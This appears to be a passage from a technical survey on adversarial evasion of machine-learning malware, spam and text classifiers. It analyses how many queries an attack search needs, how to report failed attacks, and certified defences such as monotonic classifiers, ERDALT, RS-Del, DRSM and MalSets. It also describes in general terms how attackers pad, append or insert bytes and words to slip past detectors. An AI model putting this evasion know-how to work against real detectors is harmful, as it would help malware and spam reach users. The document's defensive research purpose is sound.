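Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space. They acknowledge that a real attacker can submit only real objects, such as emails, and would have to invert the feature mapping to reach a chosen point. For example, testing a cost of 1.41 on the toy detector would require an account with 1.59 links, which no real account can have.

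Rounding to whole numbers does not restore the guarantee. Suppose an account in the toy example must keep at least two links, and the only allowed moves are removing one link or adding one reply. The shortest successful attack takes three moves, removing one link and adding two replies. Of the corner points at that distance, only the one with three added replies is a valid account, and the detector flags it. A tester who checked only that corner would wrongly conclude that evasion takes more than three moves. The averaging argument needs all the corners, including those that match no valid account.

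Side-effect features cause a similar problem, because a query meant to change one feature may change several. Immutable features don't cause this problem, because the attacker can leave them out of the search. The local search on Boolean features never uses fractional values, but it still assumes that the attacker can produce every combination of features.

The lower bounds do not carry over to real objects either. An attacker with only 50 valid objects needs at most 50 queries, whatever the cost measure. All of these results assume that the classifier is fixed and deterministic, so they do not cover a system that retrains or blocks a suspicious sender during the search.

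### Can an attack guarantee success?

In October 2026, *Phantomware* argued that no attack on malware detectors can guarantee success within a fixed number of steps. It defines E(m, D) as the set of working variants of a malicious program m that a detector D does not flag, and T as the number of steps an attack takes to produce one. The paper argues that no finite number B satisfies T ≤ B for every program, detector and attack.

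Taken literally, this is true but uninformative. "Every attack" includes one that submits the same file forever, and that one attack is enough to prove the claim. The paper then draws the stronger conclusion that no attack can guarantee even one success for every pair of program and detector. This clearly holds when no variant can evade the detector, for example because it flags every file.

*Phantomware* states that T can be arbitrarily large even when an evading variant exists, but this depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with a complete list of a program's N working variants can try them all in N queries, which either finds an evading variant or shows that none exists. For this program, B = N is therefore a valid bound against every detector that misses at least one variant on the list.

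The claim holds again if the list never ends, for instance because the attacker can always append another byte. An attack that follows fixed rules will always try the same first B variants against a detector that flags everything. A second detector could flag only those variants and pass all others. The attack would receive the same answers and try the same B variants, so it would not succeed within B steps even though nearly every variant evades. Working through the list in order would eventually succeed, but nobody could say in advance how long it would take. The same argument rules out a single bound for all programs, since some programs have more than B variants.

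A limit on file size makes the list of variants finite but rarely short. A hundred bytes of freely chosen padding already allow more than 10²⁴⁰ variants, so the bound has no practical use.

The argument does not show that attacks usually fail, since it would still hold if an attack evaded detection within ten queries for 99% of programs. *Phantomware* uses it to warn defenders against relying on attacks to supply training data, and an unpredictable number of successful variants is enough to justify that warning. The paper's own method can always produce training examples because they are feature vectors, which need not correspond to working programs.

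### One evading variant among many

Suppose exactly one of N variants evades, and the attacker sees only labels and has no reason to prefer one variant to another. At worst, the evading variant comes last and the search takes N queries. In random order, it is equally likely to be in any position, so the average is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1)/2.

If exactly one of N variants evades, an attacker who tests them in random order without repeats needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average to find it, or 500.5 for 1,000 variants. If k variants evade, the average number of queries to find the first falls to (N + 1)/(k + 1), or 91 when ten of 1,000 variants evade.

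A search that stops early can easily miss the variants that evade the classifier. If only one of 1,000 variants evades it, 100 random queries will miss that variant 90% of the time. Even with ten evading variants, the chance of missing them all is about 35%.

A search can take far fewer than N queries when the classifier's answers follow a pattern. The spammer who can append any selection of 100 ordinary sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages. But if the filter is linear and returns its score, the spammer can test the original message alone and then with each sentence appended separately. These 101 queries are enough to predict the score of every possible message. N is therefore the worst case for an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier, and it can be a large overestimate for one who can learn from the classifier's answers.

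### What a failed search over paraphrases shows

Nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence, so a text attack tries a limited number of candidates. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compare an attacker limited in this way with an imaginary one who can move continuously in any direction around the text. Both attackers may move the text's embedding, as computed by a reference model, by at most η.

They approximate the reference model and the classifier by linear functions near each text. Let γ be the text's distance from the decision boundary, and let v be the furthest that the attacker can move it towards the boundary per unit of η. The imaginary attacker succeeds if

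ηv > γ.

Continuous attackability is the share of texts for which this holds. Finite attackability is the share for which at least one of K candidate paraphrases stays within η and changes the label.

As with programs, a valid candidate that changes the label demonstrates an attack, but a failed search rules out only the K candidates it tried. In experiments on FinBERT, which classifies financial news, the search succeeded on at most 11% of 185 sentences with four candidates per sentence and on 31% with 25. With all the available candidates, at most 40 per sentence, it succeeded on 39%, whereas the continuous approximation predicted 97%.

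The success rate was still rising as the number of candidates grew, so the remaining 61% of sentences cannot count as robust. The 97% figure is not a reliable estimate of the true rate, because real paraphrases had to move further than the approximation predicted before the label changed, and a point that the imaginary attacker can reach may not correspond to any sentence.

If a search finds no attack on any of n independently drawn texts, a tester can be 95% confident that the finite attackability is at most

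1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 texts, the bound is about 3%. It applies to the same search on more texts of the same kind, and a search with different candidates may succeed far more often. Here n is the number of texts, so forty failed paraphrases of one sentence count as one trial.

A failed search is evidence of robustness if its candidates cover the permitted region densely enough. Suppose every point within 0.9η of the original has a candidate no more than 0.1η away. In the linear approximation, a failed search then rules out every attack within 0.8η. But this coverage requires at least 9^q candidates if the text can vary in q independent directions. For q = 32, a value used in some of the experiments, that is about 3 × 10³⁰.

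Searching only along the direction that changes a classifier's score fastest would take far fewer candidates, but the result would apply only to that classifier. The search also requires paraphrases that lie in that direction. In the FinBERT experiments, the largest unexplored gap along that direction was typically about 83% of the budget.

### Reporting a failed attack

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend that testers report a failed attack together with the search that produced it. Besides the budget, the similarity threshold and the attacker's access to the classifier, readers need to know:

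- Why the search stopped. It may have examined every valid object, or it may have run out of time or queries. If an exact solver stopped early, the best attack found and any proven lower bound on the cost are still useful.
- How the search generated its candidates, and how many of them were valid. In the FinBERT experiments, no paraphrase met a budget below about 0.25, so the success rate there was zero for lack of candidates. The tester should count such inputs as untested.
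- The success rate at several search sizes, which shows whether it was still rising.
- The number of independent inputs.

The tester should also measure how often the search misses attacks that exist. Some inputs may have few enough valid objects to try them all. If exhaustive search finds attacks on 80 such inputs and the faster search finds them on only 60, the faster search misses a quarter of the vulnerable inputs. It may miss a larger share when there are more objects to search.

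## Guarantees that cover every valid attack

A certificate rules out every attack in a stated class, which a failed search does not. The defender fixes the available transformations and proves that no combination of them changes the label. Trying every permitted change was enough for the toy account detector, but larger systems need a proof that covers all combinations at once.

Only the transformations have to be stated in full, because requirements on function and plausibility can only rule attacks out. A proof that covers every combination of transformations therefore covers every valid attack. However, the classifier must then also withstand attacks that nobody could use, which may reduce its accuracy.

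### Ordering programs by what an attacker can reach

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) start from a set M of available transformations. They write P ≼ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into P′ by applying any number of transformations in M.

Suppose a spammer can add words anywhere in a message but can't remove any. Then "Free prize inside" ≼ "Free prize inside. See you at the meeting", but not the reverse. Every message precedes itself, and if P ≼ P′ and P′ ≼ P″, then P ≼ P″, because the spammer can make the first set of edits and then the second. Some pairs, such as "Free prize" and "Lunch today", are unrelated. If the spammer can also swap "free" and "complimentary" in both directions, two different messages can precede each other.

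A detector with score f and threshold τ is robust if, whenever P ≼ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The definition covers only changes from malicious to harmless. The toy spam filter blocks whole-number scores above 4, so τ = 5.

### Features that can only rise

Proposition 1 gives two conditions that together make a detector robust:

- The feature mapping is monotonic: if P ≼ P′, then no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P.
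- The classifier is monotonic: raising any feature never lowers the score.

To prove this, let P be a program that the detector flags, and let P ≼ P′. By the first condition, φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature. By the second, f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). The first score is at least τ, so the second is too.

With additions only, the word counts in the toy filter meet the first condition. The weights of −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "lunch" break the second. Setting both to zero gives

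f⁺ = 2·(free) + 3·(prize),

and "Free prize inside" now scores at least 5 whatever the spammer adds. But the honest message "Free lunch after the prize meeting" also scores 5. The original filter gave it 2 and delivered it, whereas the new one blocks it. Raising the threshold to 6 would deliver this message and the spam as well.

Whether the first condition holds depends on how the system computes its features. It fails if the features are each word's share of the message, because additions can lower that share. Gimenez and colleagues reject byte histograms for the same reason. Word counts can also fall if the filter reads only the first 20 words, because a long greeting can push the advertisement past that limit. The proof does not apply to "Complimentary award inside", because no sequence of additions can produce it from the original.

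The classifier's condition must hold for the quantity that decides the label. Suppose a network computes two outputs and picks the larger:

- spam: 2·(free) + 3·(prize)
- harmless: 2·(meeting) + 1·(lunch) + 4

No weight is negative, but the difference between the outputs is the original toy score minus 4, so mentioning a meeting still works as an attack. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that a published malware detector with non-negative weights was faulty because its developers trained it with a softmax, a function that compares the outputs in this way.

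### Does every robust detector have a monotonic form?

Proposition 2 is meant as a converse. If f is robust, Gimenez and colleagues state, there are functions g and h such that

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))) for every program P,

and the combination of h followed by f is monotonic. Here g converts the features into new ones, and h converts those back into a vector that f can score.

A classifier can satisfy the stated conclusion without being robust. For any classifier, let g be the score itself and let h(s) be some feature vector with score s. Then f(h(s)) = s, which rises with s, and f(h(g(x))) = f(x). The original toy filter therefore satisfies the conclusion, even though an attacker can evade it by adding one sentence. The conclusion lacks a requirement that the new features, g(φ(P)), never fall when the attacker changes P.

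The proof does try to establish this. It orders feature vectors by their scores and infers from robustness that P ≼ P′ implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). But the definition of robustness concerns only the threshold. Consider a filter that gives a message

- 9 points if it contains "free" and "prize" but not "meeting",
- 7 points if it contains all three words, and
- 0 points otherwise.

With τ = 5, no addition gets a blocked message through, so the filter is robust. But adding "meeting" lowers the score from 9 to 7. The score could not fall if both the new features and the classifier on them were monotonic, so the stronger claim that the proof is meant to establish is false.

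A correct version replaces scores with labels. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it does not. Robustness means exactly that d(P) ≤ d(P′) whenever P ≼ P′, so d is itself a feature that the attacker cannot lower. Hence:

A detector is robust if and only if some monotonic classifier, on features that no available transformation can lower, gives the same labels.

Proposition 1 gives one direction, and the proof of the other uses d as the only feature. The statement about scores also becomes true if the detector must be robust at every threshold. If a change could lower a message's score from 9 to 7, a threshold of 8 would let the changed message through.

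*More Is Never Less* cites Gimenez and colleagues for the claim that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for robustness to additions. The claim is true for labels but not for scores at a single threshold. The corrected result also helps little in building a detector, because the feature d is the label the finished detector outputs. It does not show that anyone can learn useful monotonic features from data.

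### Learning the features from examples of attacks

Gimenez and colleagues try to learn such features with a system called ERDALT. It works with perturbation vectors, the differences φ(T(P)) − φ(P) that transformations cause. Suppose a spammer can replace "free" with "complimentary". Each replacement lowers the count of "free" by 1 and raises the count of "complimentary" by 1, so neither count is safe on its own, but their sum stays the same.

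ERDALT's first layer, L, can form such sums. It is linear and has no constant term. The layers above it, L′, form a monotonic classifier. During training, a penalty pushes every entry of L(δ) towards being non-negative for each known perturbation vector δ.

Proposition 3 states that ERDALT is robust if the set of all possible perturbation vectors is finite and known during training. Suppose n transformations turn P into P′ and change the features by δ₁, …, δₙ. Because L is linear,

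L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The inputs to L′ therefore never fall, and neither does the score. The proof requires that the penalty leave no L(δ) negative, because even a slightly negative value can add up over many repetitions. If the attacker can also reverse a change, both L(δ) and L(−δ) must be non-negative, so L(δ) must be zero and the detector must ignore the change.

The set of possible changes is plausibly finite for counts when the attacker chooses from a fixed list of sentences, but it is infinite for word shares. If a message of n words contains "free" once, appending five unrelated words changes the share of "free" by 1/(n + 5) − 1/n, which is different for every n. Knowing the whole set is even harder, because an attacker may invent a transformation after the defender has trained the detector. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and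 do not claim a certificate for it.

### Detection and robustness together

The researchers tested their detectors on Windows programs. Some detectors used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and others used 40 features the researchers had picked because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to lower. They ran eight attacks against each detector, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack, on 200 malicious programs it had caught.

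In the table, AUC is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Robustness is the share of the 200 programs for which no attack got past the detector.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
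| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that never fell in example attacks | 95.2% | 100% |

Only the model in the first row meets both conditions of Proposition 1, and it has by far the worst detection. The ordinary network on the same features also withstood every attack, so the experiment cannot show whether the first model withstood them because of its guarantee or because the attacks were too weak. Even with no evasions among 200 programs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the evasion rate is 1.5%, and that limit applies only to these eight attacks.

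The monotonic network on EMBER did worse than the ordinary one, which shows that a monotonic classifier does not protect against an attacker who can lower its features. Eight of the 200 programs (4%) evaded ERDALT. By Proposition 3, either its training examples missed some perturbation vectors or the learned layer did not satisfy the constraint for all of them.

The training data included 1,033 altered programs. Discarding every feature whose value decreased in any of them and training a random forest on the rest beat ERDALT on both measures. A random forest is not monotonic, so this method has no proof of robustness. Monotonic boosted trees trained on the same features also reached 100% robustness, with an AUC of 86.7%. Their guarantee covers attacks that change features only in the directions seen in the altered programs.

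### From one-way features to larger vocabularies

The idea of pairing one-way features with a monotonic classifier goes back to *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Incer, Theodorides and colleagues examined 13 categories of yes-or-no features to find which ones an attacker could easily change without the risk of breaking the program. They dropped features that were easy to change in both directions and kept eight categories, one of them only in part.

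Some features needed rewriting. An attacker can easily remove a trusted company's digital signature but can hardly obtain one, so the feature became "not signed by this company", which the attacker can only switch on. A count of file operations became a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.

At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. The difference, which Incer and colleagues call the cost of security, reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the discarded features.

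They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either classifier flagged it. One such pair detected about 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotonic classifier alone detected 56%, and no permitted change could hide those programs. An attacker might still hide the 17% that only the other classifier detected. A guarantee for some inputs can thus reduce accuracy much less than a guarantee for all of them.

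The proof relies on their judgement about what is easy for an attacker. They concede that an attacker could probably replace an imported library function with another way to do the same thing. Several features also come from running the program, and malware that recognises the test environment can lower them by staying inactive. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonic classifiers to execution logs, where each new line can raise the score but never lower it. This protects against added activity but not missing activity.

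MalSets, the detector in *More Is Never Less*, extends the guarantee to features that did not exist during training. In its data on Android apps, 85% of the distinct feature strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets converts each string into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. If S is the app's original set of strings, o the added set and r the resulting list, then

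r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S).

A final layer with non-negative weights turns the list into a score, so additions cannot lower it. A sum would not guarantee this, because harmless strings with negative values could cancel suspicious ones.

No attack in five families evaded MalSets, even with up to 100 pieces of added code, and its accuracy on unaltered apps matched that of the best existing detectors. But MalSets cannot use anything in an app as evidence that the app is harmless, so it could not detect malware that differed from ordinary apps only by lacking something. Its guarantee also does not cover attacks that remove or obfuscate code.

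### Certificates by edit distance

A certificate can instead allow every kind of change but limit the total amount. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures this amount by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one file into another.

The method is a form of randomized smoothing, which classifies many random variants of an input and takes a vote. It deletes each byte with probability p and submits the shortened files to an ordinary classifier. Let μ be the probability that a shortened file gets the label "malicious". With a majority vote, the method labels the program malicious if μ is at least 1/2.

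Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is the same as for the original file. In the worst case, every other shortened file changes its vote from malicious to harmless. The new share of malicious votes is therefore at least

μ − (1 − pʳ).

Insertions and deletions do no more damage than substitutions, so the bound holds for any mixture of r edits. The label is safe as long as the bound stays at or above 1/2, which gives a certified radius of

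r* = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋.

For p = 0.995 and μ = 0.9, the radius is 101 bytes, and it rises to only 138 bytes if every vote is malicious. Huang and colleagues estimate μ from 4,000 random deletions, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius but leaves the classifier less to work with:

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
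|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

Defenders mainly fear that malware will pass as harmless, so they can require fewer malicious votes before labeling a file malware. On Sleipnir2, this raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes with almost no change in error rates, but the radius for harmless programs fell to 1 byte.

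Two published attacks that edit file headers typically change 17 and 58 bytes, well within these radii. Three others change about 17 KB, 35 KB and 2.1 MB. All five aim to keep the program working, so a certificate for 137 bytes leaves out many valid attacks. It also covers an enormous number of files that would not run.

A guarantee for text can be harmful if it covers edits that change the correct label. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one word around "He likes cat" must give all three sentences the same label, so at least one label is wrong. Gosch and colleagues measured this problem, called over-robustness, on graphs.

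In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to texts of varying length by deleting a larger share of a long text than of a short one. On four tasks, including spam detection, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier certified methods, and accuracy was at most two percentage points lower. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for preserved meaning.

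### Certificates for blocks of bytes

Many attacks on program files put all their new content in one place. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, use this restriction to certify much larger changes. They divide a file of up to 2 MB into n windows of w bytes, classify each window separately and take a majority vote. A block of b altered bytes touches at most

Δ = ⌈b/w⌉ + 1

windows, with the extra one for a block that straddles a boundary. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two. If ties count as malicious, a program is safe whenever its malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. With eight windows and a block smaller than one window, Δ = 2, so a vote of six to two is enough. No random sampling is involved, and the certificate holds with certainty.

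Certified accuracy is the share of test programs that the detector both labels correctly and certifies:

| Windows | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Size of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undefended) | 98.61% | None | None |
| 4 | 98.18% | 12.20% | 200 KB |
| 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% | 250 KB |
| 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% | 80 KB |
| 24 | 90.24% | 45.10% | 240 KB |

The comparison for Δ = 2 favours many windows partly because using more windows makes the blocks smaller. At about 250 KB, 24 windows still certify slightly more programs than eight, but ordinary accuracy is more than seven points lower. A small window often contains too little of the program to show that it is malicious.

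The count of affected windows is correct for overwritten bytes and for additions at the end, but not for insertions elsewhere. Take windows of three words:

"free prize inside | claim your gift | before Friday noon"

Adding "hello" at the start gives

"hello free prize | inside claim your | gift before Friday | noon".

The formula allows for two affected windows, but every window has changed. Saha and colleagues suspect that such shifts explain why an attack that extends the file header succeeded against 72% of programs with four windows and 78% with eight. The attack succeeded against only 1% with 24 windows, but this is an experimental result that the certificate does not guarantee.

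Gibert and colleagues fix this problem by padding a program's header and each of its sections to a whole number of windows before classification. Inserting content between sections then leaves the windows of other sections unchanged. Inserting content in the middle of a section can still shift the rest of that section.

Since new windows add votes without replacing old ones, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ against insertions. This is one vote too few if some of the new content goes into a partly filled window. Suppose windows hold 10 bytes and a 19-byte program has two malicious votes. Its lead of two meets the requirement, since Δ is 2 for an insertion of 10 bytes. But appending 10 bytes can change the second vote and add a harmless one, so the program is classified as harmless by two votes to one. A lead of Δ + 1 is enough. With hundreds of windows per program, the correction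 would probably change the results very little.

With windows of 1,024 bytes, one of their detectors had an ordinary accuracy of 96.46%, against 96.71% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 95.50% for insertions a tenth of the file's size and 87.50% for insertions half its size. Certified accuracy fell to zero when the insertion was as large as the file, because the attacker then controls about half of the votes. A monotonic classifier's guarantee covers additions of any size.

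### Matching a certificate to the criteria

The accuracy figures below come from different datasets, so they show the cost of each defence but do not rank the detectors.

| Guarantee | Changes covered | Cost | Valid attacks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic classifier (Incer and colleagues) | Any number of changes that only raise features | Detection falls from 74.6% to 61.9% | Removing or replacing telltale features |
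| Edit distance (*RS-Del*, 99.5% deleted) | Any edits, typically up to 137 bytes | Accuracy falls from 98.9% to 96.5% | Larger changes |
| Eight windows (*DRSM*) | One overwritten or appended block of up to 250 KB, for 40.85% of programs | Accuracy falls from 98.61% to 97.79% | Insertions that shift later bytes, edits scattered across many windows |
| Aligned windows (Gibert and colleagues) | Blocks inserted between sections, if small relative to the file | Accuracy falls from 96.71% to 96.46% | Insertions as large as the file, edits scattered across many windows |

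As with Theorem 1 of Pierazzi and colleagues, a certificate protects against a stated attacker only if everything the attacker can reach lies inside the certified set. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), for example, adds random noise to groups of features and computes a radius, which is how much noise a prediction can withstand. This radius covers attacks on real programs only if someone also bounds how far each valid change, including its side effects, can move the features.

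Under the ordering ≼, a monotonic detector that withstands each permitted change also withstands any number of them combined. Edit distances, however, add up, so ten edits of 20 bytes can together exceed a radius of 137 even though each one is well inside it. The proof must also cover any cleaning or truncation before classification, as the example of the filter that reads only 20 words shows.

The tester can still search for attacks on inputs without a certificate. Suppose a defender certifies 60 of 100 malicious programs against a stated set of changes, and a search finds valid attacks within that set on 25 of the other 40. Then between 60% and 75% of the programs withstand every valid attack in the set. This range narrows if a stronger search finds more attacks or a tighter proof certifies more programs.
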